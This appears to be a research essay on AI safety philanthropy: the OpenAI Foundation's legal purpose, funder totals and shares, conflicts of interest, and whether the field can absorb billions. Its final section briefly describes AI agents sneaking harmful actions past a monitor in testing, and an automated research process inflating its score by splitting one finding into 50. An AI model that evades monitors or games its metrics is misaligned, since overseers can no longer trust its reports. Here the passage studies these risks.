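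Under the 2016 bylaws, OpenAI's nonprofit could make grants "for the purposes expressed in" its certificate of incorporation. An unrestricted grant to a food bank might not serve those purposes, because the food bank could spend all of it on rice and diesel. OpenAI's lawyers read the mission broadly in 2025, but even their examples involved technology. One nonprofit was building AI tools for journalists, and another was using AI to give asylum seekers updates on their cases.

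The terms of this grant make it harder to defend than the dataset. Feeding people is charitable, but it doesn't usually make AGI more beneficial. The grant is easier to defend if the Foundation chooses only groups with a real interest in AI, as its community fund is supposed to do. The Foundation could remove most of the doubt by asking each group to spend some of the money on using AI or preparing for its effects.

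### Malaria nets

Of the four grants, malaria nets are probably the best at saving lives but the worst fit for the charitable purpose. An imaginative lawyer could still argue that a child who dies of malaria next year will never benefit from AGI, so saving that child increases the share of humanity that does. The lawyer could also use the argument for sharing AGI's proceeds with the world's poorest people.

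One objection is that this reasoning would justify any use of the money, since police officers also keep people alive until AGI arrives and all spending would distribute the proceeds. The words "artificial general intelligence" would then describe the source of the money without limiting its purpose. Judges usually try to give each important term in a document some effect, which counts against this reading.

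The original certificate supports that reply. If the nonprofit shut down, its remaining assets could go to almost any charity, including a religious one, or to a government for a public purpose. The drafters evidently knew how to allow a wide choice of causes, but did so only for assets left after a shutdown.

A grant that only buys malaria nets therefore probably falls outside the purpose, although the argument about sharing AGI's proceeds would be stronger if AGI were producing them. The Foundation could more safely pay for AI that predicts where malaria will spread, and perhaps for the nets needed to test whether the predictions save lives.

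### What the purpose favors

A grant can be legal without being the best use of the money, so a charity's directors shouldn't take legality as proof that they chose well. For example, a charity whose purpose is to ensure that every child in a seaside town can swim safely may lawfully buy goggles. But if children are drowning because the beach has no lifeguard, its purpose gives it much more reason to hire one, though buying goggles would still be legal.

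The most demanding word in the Foundation's purpose is "ensure". Someone trying to ensure a result looks first for whatever could prevent it. That favors alignment research and independent testing over the other grants, if the danger is serious and money can reduce it. The words "benefits all of humanity" also give the directors good reasons to make medicines and public services ready for AGI. The directors have the weakest reasons to fund work that would be just as valuable in a world without AGI.

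The reasons for this ranking are moral and practical, and the attorneys general couldn't make the Foundation budget by it. No court is likely to order the Foundation to spend 40 percent on safety. The board might get into legal trouble if it made no safety grants and also let the Safety and Security Committee do nothing, because the Foundation would resemble the nonprofit that abandoned its hospital. An active committee would make that case much harder to bring, even if every grant went to medicine.

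To make their choices easier to judge, the directors could briefly explain in writing how each large grant serves the purpose and which alternatives they rejected. Not For Private Gain calls for similar records of the committee's safety decisions. They would be useful for grants too, because matching the certificate's wording isn't enough to justify a grant. For example, a director who thinks another $10 million of alignment research would achieve nothing has no good reason to approve it.

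## Who pays for AI safety now, and what Foundation money would change

How much another $10 million of alignment research would achieve depends partly on how much money the field already has. Charitable donors gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that Manifund, a website for public grantmaking, updated on 1 November. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars, with shares rounded.

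| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
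| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Many of the entries are guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, so a three-year grant counts in full in the first year. Its $409 million for 2025 combines two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate. Manifund started from the $130 million in AI resilience grants the Foundation was finalizing in June, so the figure includes money for work on pandemics and young people. Without the Foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion.

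Narrower definitions give lower totals. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a model of future donations, counts only "strict" AI safety and uses a 2025 total of $220 million. That looks too low. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations).

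### One fortune behind most of the money

In 2025 Coefficient Giving provided almost three-quarters of the philanthropic total. The next three funders together provided 22 percent.

The money is even more concentrated than the table suggests. Most of Coefficient Giving's budget comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, with just over $200 million of it from other donors. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, previously the fund's only donor, is funding the rest.

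Some grantees depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a new $68 million grant from it over three years, or about $23 million a year. Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists two 2026 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, totaling $646,000. Other groups have a better mix of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group. One of them is Coefficient Giving, and the announcement's summary doesn't list how much each gave.

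### Companies and governments

Company spending is much harder to estimate because safety rarely appears as a separate cost. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, though it has no separate staff figure for Anthropic. Those categories include safety teams' salaries and computing, but nobody outside the companies can separate these from other spending.

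Headcounts offer a rough alternative. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Parmy Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people who each cost $1 million a year, the companies spend about $300 million a year on them. Computing could easily cost more than the staff, so the true total might be several times higher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, but its author doubts that they measure effort well, since a company can do a lot of safety work without publishing it.

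Company funding for outside researchers is easier to see, and it is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several charities and donors. It raised a little over $10 million in total, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and one round attracted over 100 proposals for 11 awards. Companies are more generous with computing. Manifund reports that Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, to study the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits of up to $50,000 for the company's training service.

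Governments pay for safety institutes and some university research, but the funding figures for their programs can't be added up into a usable annual total. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, some of which comes from companies and charities. A joint program of two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million per award. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

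Only the philanthropic total is good enough to compare with the Foundation's budget. It probably leaves out a large part of the world's alignment research, which happens inside companies. It leaves out much less of the independent testing and policy work, because people don't want AI companies to pay for it.

### Why Coefficient Giving wants more funders

Coefficient Giving would like to provide a smaller share of the field's funding, and its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons.

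- Good Ventures turns down some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff think are excellent. For example, a conservative group working on AI policy may be a poor fit for it.
- Policy groups need donors who suit their audience. European officials may pay more attention to a group with European backers.
- One dominant funder's mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. A smaller fund had already been paying for some of that work.
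- The field as a whole has too little money. Philanthropy to limit climate change was about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated was 20 times as much as AI safety received in 2024.

For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes. It was recruiting donors when it wrote this, so it had an interest in giving a high number. But the reasoning is sound for at least some grantees, because many don't want a single donor to provide most of their budget. If a group has $5 million from Good Ventures and won't take more unless another donor matches the increase, a new donor's $1 million allows Good Ventures to add another $1 million.

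The OpenAI Foundation would help with some of these problems more than others. It has plenty of money, and its staff might spot things that Coefficient Giving misses. It would be much less useful to a policy group that needs to look independent of the AI industry. The Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, so its funding is unlikely to make a senator who distrusts AI companies trust the group more.

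### Money from the AI listings

In September 2026, Berger told Semafor that donors could soon give about $40 billion a year from AI wealth if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies was starting to depend on the companies' own valuations.

Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company has also promised 5 percent of its shares to its public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same price. Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching program, which once matched early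 hires' donations three to one.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The company says much of its safety research will stay in-house, and the one use it has suggested for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The founders' personal giving is more promising for safety. If they gave away 10 percent of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to safety, safety would get $1.1 billion annually, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

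But donors may give much more slowly. The $40 billion estimate assumes that each year they spend a tenth of roughly $400 billion in assets, about half of which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. In a debate with Berger in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people in earlier booms gave only 1 or 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, donors would give $6 billion a year to all causes combined.

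Reich especially dislikes donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them wait indefinitely to choose a charity. Berger replied that these accounts pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich answered that some donors never give the money away, which you can't see from an average. But he thought anyone who really expects AGI within ten years should want to spend quickly, because charity may be less useful in a world of abundance.

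The money could arrive suddenly. Chuzeville's model covers only the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and in its main scenario their giving to strict AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. It jumps because the model assumes that both can turn a lot of stock into cash in the same year, and Chuzeville presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast. The model values the Anthropic founders' money at $78 billion, which the $112 billion pledge already exceeds. Real donors will probably increase their giving less abruptly, if only because many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

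### How large the Foundation would be

Spread over ten years, the Foundation's $25 billion pledge comes to $2.5 billion a year. Some of that will go to curing diseases. If a tenth of the pledge went to safety, that would be $250 million a year. At the other extreme, the Foundation could give away 5 percent of its $167 billion each year, about $8.4 billion, and spend it all on safety.

The table compares these amounts with what donors gave in 2025 and with what donors other than the Foundation expect to give in 2026. The last column assumes that these other donors keep giving $1.6 billion a year.

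| Foundation's yearly safety budget | Compared with the 2025 total | Compared with other donors in 2026 | Foundation's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 44% | 16% | 13% |
| $2.5 billion | 4.4 times | 1.6 times | 61% |
| $8.4 billion | 15 times | 5 times | 84% |

A tenth of the pledge would make the Foundation the field's second-largest funder, slightly ahead of Longview Philanthropy. That would be a big change for some grantees but wouldn't transform the field. The same amount would have mattered much more a year earlier, because other funders were giving about a third as much.

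The whole pledge would make the Foundation the dominant funder of AI safety, and the 5 percent budget would be far larger than any funding the field has had. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database of AI safety grants, which totaled $2.8 billion in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. A budget of $8.4 billion would be more than twice that in a single year. Giving safety most of the Foundation's money is therefore a very different proposal from giving it a tenth.

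### What a very large funder does to a field

New money can raise pay faster than it produces research. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $300,000 each. If donors add $100 million a year for salaries and nobody new joins, average pay rises to $400,000 and the field does no more work than before. Higher pay should attract some new people, which is why Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries. But some would come from the safety teams of AI companies. They would be freer to publish their findings, though the companies would have fewer people to catch problems before release.

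Grantmakers are scarce too. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving and, in July 2026, Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences, where he led the AI safety program. At the start of November, Schmidt Sciences hadn't named his successor or announced awards from any of its three 2026 safety competitions, two of which had decisions due that summer. The delay may have other causes. Still, a new foundation that hires experienced people from its peers adds less to the field than you'd expect from its budget, at least for the first year or two.

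A dominant funder also shapes what researchers study. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, certification of data centers and off-switches. The Foundation's plans for model safety lean more toward testing models and understanding how they work. Both are useful, but graduate students choosing a topic will notice which kind of work has ten times as much funding. Manifund notes that the Foundation also has no way for safety researchers to apply for grants. This leaves the choice of topics even more to the Foundation's staff.

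Other donors might withdraw if they think the Foundation's money is enough. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of its managers, says that few others funded AI safety when the fund started in 2017, whereas several grantmakers now have large programs. It also cites legal difficulties and better uses of the managers' time, and a successor opened immediately, so the closure is only weak evidence that big donors drive out small ones. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

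Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, on condition that other donors gave another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, after expecting to recommend at most $28 million.

Coefficient Giving's response would matter most, because AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. Suppose the Foundation took over $250 million of its alignment grants, and Coefficient Giving moved $100 million of the savings to malaria. AI safety would gain only $150 million, and the Foundation would in effect have paid for malaria nets that it probably couldn't lawfully buy itself. Conversely, if the Foundation's science grants covered research that Coefficient Giving would have funded, Coefficient Giving might spend more on safety. Coefficient Giving says it will keep expanding its AI work as long as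 it finds good opportunities, so large withdrawals seem unlikely for now.

The last problem is that the money could stop. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have arrived and that the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. A field of $1.6 billion can survive a loss like that. But a field that got 61 percent of its money from the OpenAI Foundation would lose most of its budget if the Foundation changed its mind or OpenAI's shares collapsed.

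### Can OpenAI's critics take the money?

Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has a new grant from Coefficient Giving of more than $70 million over two years. Other donors would have to give Redwood more than $35 million a year to bring Coefficient Giving's share of its budget below half. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about that much to all its grantees in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation could easily match Coefficient Giving's grant, but it also has more to lose from Redwood's findings than any other donor.

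The Foundation held about $140 billion of OpenAI stock at the end of 2025. If a safety report lowered the share price by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion on paper, more than five times a $250 million safety budget. Its directors could care about that loss without being greedy, because they could sincerely believe that the money would have saved more lives than the report did. A researcher who hoped for another grant could work this out without being told, and might soften a conclusion or choose a topic less likely to hurt the share price.

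Other funders evidently take this kind of conflict seriously. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grantees may want regulated. AsiaOne reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do anything similar, because nearly all its assets are OpenAI stock.

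Relying on Coefficient Giving is risky. A group that gets 90 percent of its money from one donor could close if that donor loses interest. With two donors giving 45 percent each, it would probably survive losing one, though with painful layoffs. Coefficient Giving is also popular with Anthropic's executives, and Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". As Anthropic's founders and employees start giving, more of the money for testing OpenAI will come from people who own shares in its main rival.

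Having money from both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees would help with some of this, because a laboratory funded by one group would have less reason to go easy on the other group's company. It wouldn't help when the two companies want the same thing. If both opposed a law that would delay new models by six months, both groups of donors might be reluctant to fund researchers who supported it.

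For groups that test or criticize OpenAI, the conflict of interest from taking Foundation money seems worse than dependence on Coefficient Giving, unless the Foundation covers only a small share of the budget and pays in advance. For most alignment research, the source of the money matters less, so the benefit of a second large funder probably outweighs the conflict of interest.

The Foundation could therefore help its critics without funding them, by paying for much of the alignment research that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy now support. That includes the work of Resolution, a new organization that recently received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The two funders could then spend more on independent testing and policy, and testers would have a better chance of finding several donors who own no OpenAI stock. This would work only if the two funders kept the money in AI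 safety, so the Foundation should talk to them before making its largest grants.

### Is safety still neglected?

AI safety funding has grown from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of a field's budget does about the same amount of good. By that rule, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves about 31 percent of what it would have achieved in 2025. The rule is crude, and it assumes the problem stayed the same size. Coefficient Giving's staff think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they used to expect, which would make the work more urgent and offset part of the decline.

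The comparison with climate change has also weakened. If climate philanthropy is still $9 billion to $15 billion a year, it is now only five to eight times as large as AI safety philanthropy. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* calls the Foundation's part of philanthropy "already fairly crowded" and argues that donors have more money than ideas. Whether the field could use billions well is a separate question, but advocates can no longer cite 2024 budgets to show that safety is neglected.

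The amount large donors give to AI safety has grown much more than the number of large donors, and most rich people still ignore the field. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame hadn't yet brought in many new ones.

The prospect of new money from other donors weakens the case for promising safety a fixed share of the Foundation's budget for ten years. By 2028, Anthropic's founders could be giving billions to the field, and the Foundation's grants might add little. The founders could also have given very little by then, or have lost much of their wealth. Committing $2.5 billion a year now would be a bet on one of those outcomes. Setting the safety budget each year would let the board respond to what other donors did.

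The same forecast strengthens the case for spending soon. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to an organization today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time. A laboratory that gets $5 million in early 2027 could have 15 trained researchers by the time the larger donations arrive. Without that early money, it may only be starting to advertise for staff. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor are making a similar bet. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, they expect a lot of money to arrive soon and think there are too few organizations to use it.

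Other causes will also get some of the new money. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, and AsiaOne reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are also courting Anthropic's employees. The Foundation has to compare causes, so funding for the others matters too. If donors doubled the money for both AI safety and malaria, an extra dollar would do less good in each, but the choice between them might not change much.

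Even a very large wave of donations could leave some safety work short of money. Donors whose wealth is in AI stock may be slow to fund research on how to halt AI development, or groups that want to make AI companies pay for the damage their models cause. The donors least likely to have that conflict of interest still give relatively little. Astralis expects to provide about 5 percent of the field's money in 2026. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or at most about €17 million a year.

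## Can AI safety use billions of dollars well?

If the OpenAI Foundation spent $2.5 billion a year on AI safety, it would give more than all the field's other donors together expect to give in 2026. How much good that would do depends on the field's room for more funding, which is how much more it could spend before the results per dollar fell sharply. That room can grow over time, since a laboratory with ten researchers can't spend $100 million well next year but might in five years if it trained people.

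### Experienced researchers

Plenty of people want to work on AI safety. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Britain's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for its first alignment grants, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

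These numbers don't mean the field could grow tenfold. The MATS mentors ranked only 189 applicants, so offering places to all of them would have increased the class by half. The mentors might have ranked more people if they'd had more places, but there were only about 100 mentors, and training more takes years.

The AISI numbers are also less impressive when converted to money. AISI's program had £27 million, so the 60 projects received at most £450,000 each on average. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would cost about £18 million, and funding all 800 applications, good and bad, would cost £360 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a maximum grant of £1 million, so larger grants might have attracted more ambitious teams. The same page said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, so the OpenAI Foundation could probably find some good projects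 just by asking for the rest of the shortlist.

MATS is expanding to three cohorts a year. If each takes 120 fellows and 80 percent of them stay in the field, which is roughly what MATS reports for its alumni, it will add nearly 290 people a year. At $500,000 each for salary, computing and overheads, employing them would cost about $144 million a year, though AI companies would hire some of them anyway. Other programs train people too, but the field would need many programs the size of MATS to use another $2.5 billion.

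### Grantmakers who can judge the work

Someone also has to decide which researchers to fund. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving published a hiring appeal titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

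The Counterfactual, a blog about AI safety and philanthropy, estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers. Giving away another $2.5 billion a year would take 83 more if each handled $30 million a year, or 25 more if each handled $100 million, though those 25 would have much less time to check each grant.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that grantmakers were the problem. He named five organizations he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to evaluate applicants, and gives away millions on their advice. The appeal's author replied that such a group might want money from someone other than Coefficient Giving, might have no further projects good enough to fund, or might be waiting for a busy grantmaker to review its plans. The OpenAI Foundation could help in the first and third cases.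 In the second case, more money would only fund weaker projects.

The best evidence that the field had room to grow comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which Berger reports increased its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The Counterfactual quotes a grantmaker who thought that tripling the team's staff had roughly tripled its grants without lowering their impact per dollar. People judge their own grants generously, so impact per dollar may have fallen somewhat. Still, a team that tripled its spending should have noticed if good projects had been running out.

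Grantmakers could save time by judging projects and people separately. At present an applicant has to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it. *What's wrong with grantmaking* recommends copying the Institute for Progress, a think tank that pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the writer doesn't want to lead the project. The institute then helps look for a leader. This could produce more good plans, but somebody still has to judge whether the leader is competent.

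### Organizations, computing and access to models

Few AI safety organizations can hire the people and track the money that a $100 million grant requires. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), notes for a talk by the head of Manifund, lists three large grants from Coefficient Giving: $60 million to MATS, $25 million to the training group BlueDot Impact and $25 million to FAR.AI. Each covered two or three years, so even MATS got at most $30 million a year. At $25 million a year per grantee, the OpenAI Foundation would need 100 grantees to spend $2.5 billion a year.

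Universities could take some of the money. Applicants to AISI came from 466 institutions, many of which presumably already manage large research budgets. Universities are less suited to urgent work, such as testing a model in the two weeks before its release.

Founders of new organizations are also scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for them through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to take on "unsolved problems that no one owns." *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says in a footnote that extra grantmakers could find more founders, so the shortage of founders is partly a result of the shortage of grantmakers.

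Computing is easier to buy. Each MATS fellow gets $8,000 a month for computing, more than the $5,000 monthly stipend. Access to the most advanced models is harder to get. An outsider can pay to use a released model but usually can't inspect its internal workings or study an unreleased one unless the company allows it. The OpenAI Foundation's right to use OpenAI's models and staff gives it an advantage over other donors here, though it isn't clear whether the foundation can share that access with its grantees.

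### Two plans for spending billions

In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran an essay contest that asked what entrants would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation. Two entries, *How to actually spend billions on AI safety* from The Counterfactual and one from Pathways AI, start from the view that existing safety groups can't absorb the money, but they propose very different ways to spend it.

| Proposal | What the money would buy | Cost | How soon |
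|---|---|---|---|
| The Counterfactual: publicity | Films, advertising and help for campaign groups | Billions in total; $200 million to $300 million for a blockbuster film | At once |
| The Counterfactual: politics | Lobbying, and support for politicians who favor AI safety laws | Billions in total | At once |
| The Counterfactual: capacity | Training for grantmakers, senior researchers' pay, computing, prizes and an endowment | $500,000 to $1 million a year per senior researcher; prizes of $1 billion | Alongside the first two |
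| Pathways AI: new organizations | Research to choose ideas, founders to run them, and early funding | Billions a year; at least $1 billion each for a few successes over their lifetimes | No timetable |
| Pathways AI: financial guarantees | Insurance against AI disasters, cheap AI for poorer governments, and promises to buy new products | No figure | No timetable |

The Counterfactual argues that safety research achieves little unless the law makes companies use it. In a spring 2026 poll of American voters by Yale students, only 24 percent rated AI as an important issue, which put it near the bottom of a list of 30. But the post's own example suggests that publicity is hard to buy. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and good reviews, took about $713,000 at American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The Counterfactual proposes making films for streaming services,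 where *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million households, but a second film could easily flop too.

Tax rules on lobbying and candidates would prohibit much of the politics budget, and the post itself says the Foundation might not be allowed to follow the plan. It would also be hard to spend billions on politics. The Counterfactual says the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while one pro-AI political committee had $125 million and Meta was spending $65 million on state elections. Matching all of that would cost $295 million.

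The industry's lead has also shrunk since the post appeared. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the best-known pro-AI committee had raised nothing in the previous quarter, and that committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of election money.

Only the third part of the plan would pay for much AI safety work in the strict sense. Hiring 1,000 senior researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, if that many were willing to leave AI companies. An endowment could take any amount, but it would only postpone deciding how to spend the money.

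Pathways AI proposes that the Foundation work like a venture studio, an investment firm that develops its own ideas for companies and recruits people to run them. It notes that Sutter Hill, one such firm, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The comparison is too optimistic for AI safety. A startup with thousands of paying customers can use $300 million to reach more, but a new alignment laboratory has no customers and may not yet know which experiments to run. The plan would work better for Pathways AI's main examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity, where companies can sell software or air filters.

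Financial guarantees would let the Foundation use its wealth without spending most of it. One proposal is a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, to cover the worst losses from rogue AI agents or AI-assisted attacks. Hospitals and local governments could then buy insurance that the market doesn't offer. If the Foundation promised to cover a $5 billion loss with a 2 percent annual chance, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. But the Foundation would have to sell OpenAI shares to pay claims, and an AI disaster could lower the price of those shares just when hospitals needed the money.

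Another list, *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, includes rewards for AI systems that report misbehavior by themselves or other AIs. When the list appeared in November 2025, its author thought donors had much better opportunities and should save these ideas for later.

### Is $10 billion a year impossible?

The critic of *$1 billion is not enough* who thought it close to impossible to give away $10 billion productively based this partly on Coefficient Giving's record. Coefficient Giving had committed founders and years of practice, but it took until 2025 to direct $1 billion in a year, so the critic didn't expect it to absorb $25 billion.

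Coefficient Giving's own reports indirectly support the claim that it had never directed $1 billion in a year before 2025. Berger wrote that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, "the most in our history," up more than 50 percent from 2024. If the 2024 total had reached $1 billion, the 2025 total would have been above $1.5 billion, which Berger would hardly have described as "over $1 billion." A year before 2024 could have come in just above $1 billion, but that seems unlikely because the organization directed little more than $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025.

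It's less clear why growth took so long. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says that Coefficient Giving spent its first decade learning about grantmaking and building a team that could give away billions. That supports the critic. But the report also says that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was approaching the rate at which its founders would need to give to spend their fortune in their lifetimes. So the donors' plans also affected how fast giving grew.

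Growth has been much faster since then. In 2026, Coefficient Giving should give about $1 billion in AI grants and another $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, so its total giving should roughly double in a year. GiveWell's researchers do much of the work on the second billion, which shows how a donor can grow faster by using others' expertise.

The OpenAI Foundation has reportedly approved about $1 billion in eight months, also across many causes. If it doubled its giving every year from there, it would pass $10 billion in the fourth year. The critic is probably right about next year, but the record doesn't show that $10 billion would still be impossible in 2030.

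### How health and cash transfers compare

Donors can give to global health quickly because much of the money pays for more of the same work. People who have delivered a million mosquito nets know roughly how to deliver the next million. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving added $3.5 billion to its support for GiveWell's recommendations, for a total of $4.5 billion over 2026–2028. Reid (2026) says in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that $2 billion of the new money is for malaria. That is more than all donors combined expect to give to AI safety in 2026, though the $2 billion covers two years.

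Even in health, funders need more staff to give away more money. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years.

*$1 billion is not enough* says the best health and poverty charities could probably take nearly $50 billion a year if donors would pay $10,000 to save a life instead of $5,000. GiveWell made a smaller change of this kind in 2026, when it lowered its standard from eight times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to six times. It expected this to allow about $90 million of extra grants that year. Halving the standard would allow more, and GiveWell could find more projects with a bigger staff. But $90 million is about 0.2 percent of $50 billion, so the $50 billion figure looks far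 too high for the next few years.

Cash transfers are the simplest case. At $1,000 per family, $1 billion reaches a million families, and the last of them needs the money about as much as the first. GiveDirectly still has to find those families and prevent theft. Berger says GiveDirectly once grew from 250 to 950 employees.

Health research can absorb large sums more easily than AI safety can, but less easily than cash transfers. New scientists take years to train, but medicine already has large laboratories with staff and equipment. The Foundation could give $40 million to one cancer center at the University of North Carolina, while AISI's alignment grants averaged less than a sixtieth of that.

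Funding for AI safety has recently grown faster than GiveWell's. GiveWell's commitments will have grown about 2.4 times between 2025 and 2026, while donors' expected commitments to AI safety more than tripled, though multi-year grants inflate that figure. But GiveWell can better tell when it is growing too fast, because it can estimate how many lives the next grant will save and stop if the number is too low. A funder of alignment research has to rely mostly on the judgment of a few experts, some of whom will want grants themselves.

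### Paying AI to do the research

If AI systems can do alignment research, funders can buy more of it without waiting for more people to train. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the testing group Apollo Research, proposes doing this in stages.

1. A team gets about $5 million for a year, of which $3 million is for computing. It builds an automated research process and tries to show that spending more on it produces better safety results.
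2. If the results are good, the team gets about $14 million, including $10 million to run the process on a larger scale.
3. If the results keep improving, the team gets about $108 million, of which $100 million is for running the process. This could come only a few months after the second grant.

The team would have to publish enough for others to benefit from its methods. If the process still worked well at $100 million, a funder could try $1 billion.

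This approach best suits work on catching misbehavior. One group of AI agents could try to sneak harmful actions past a monitor while another group improved the monitor, and researchers could count how many got through. Apollo Research is building a product for monitoring AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this work, but the reasoning is sound.

The main danger is that the process learns to improve the score without improving safety. For example, if the score is the number of dangerous patterns found inside a model, an AI system could split one pattern into 50 similar ones and report a huge success. The proposal calls for ending a process's funding if this happens, but people might not notice until they had spent the $100 million. One commenter thought a grant that large should solve a sizable part of the problem, and doubted that a good score would prove it had.

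The case for automated research is weakest in the areas that most need new ideas. The proposal's author found that models were good at writing code but poor at coming up with original approaches to alignment. Models have improved quickly, so that may no longer be true, but checking their ideas could still be slow. If a thousand AI agents produced 200 plausible papers a week, and each researcher could check two a week, the field would need 100 researchers just to check them.

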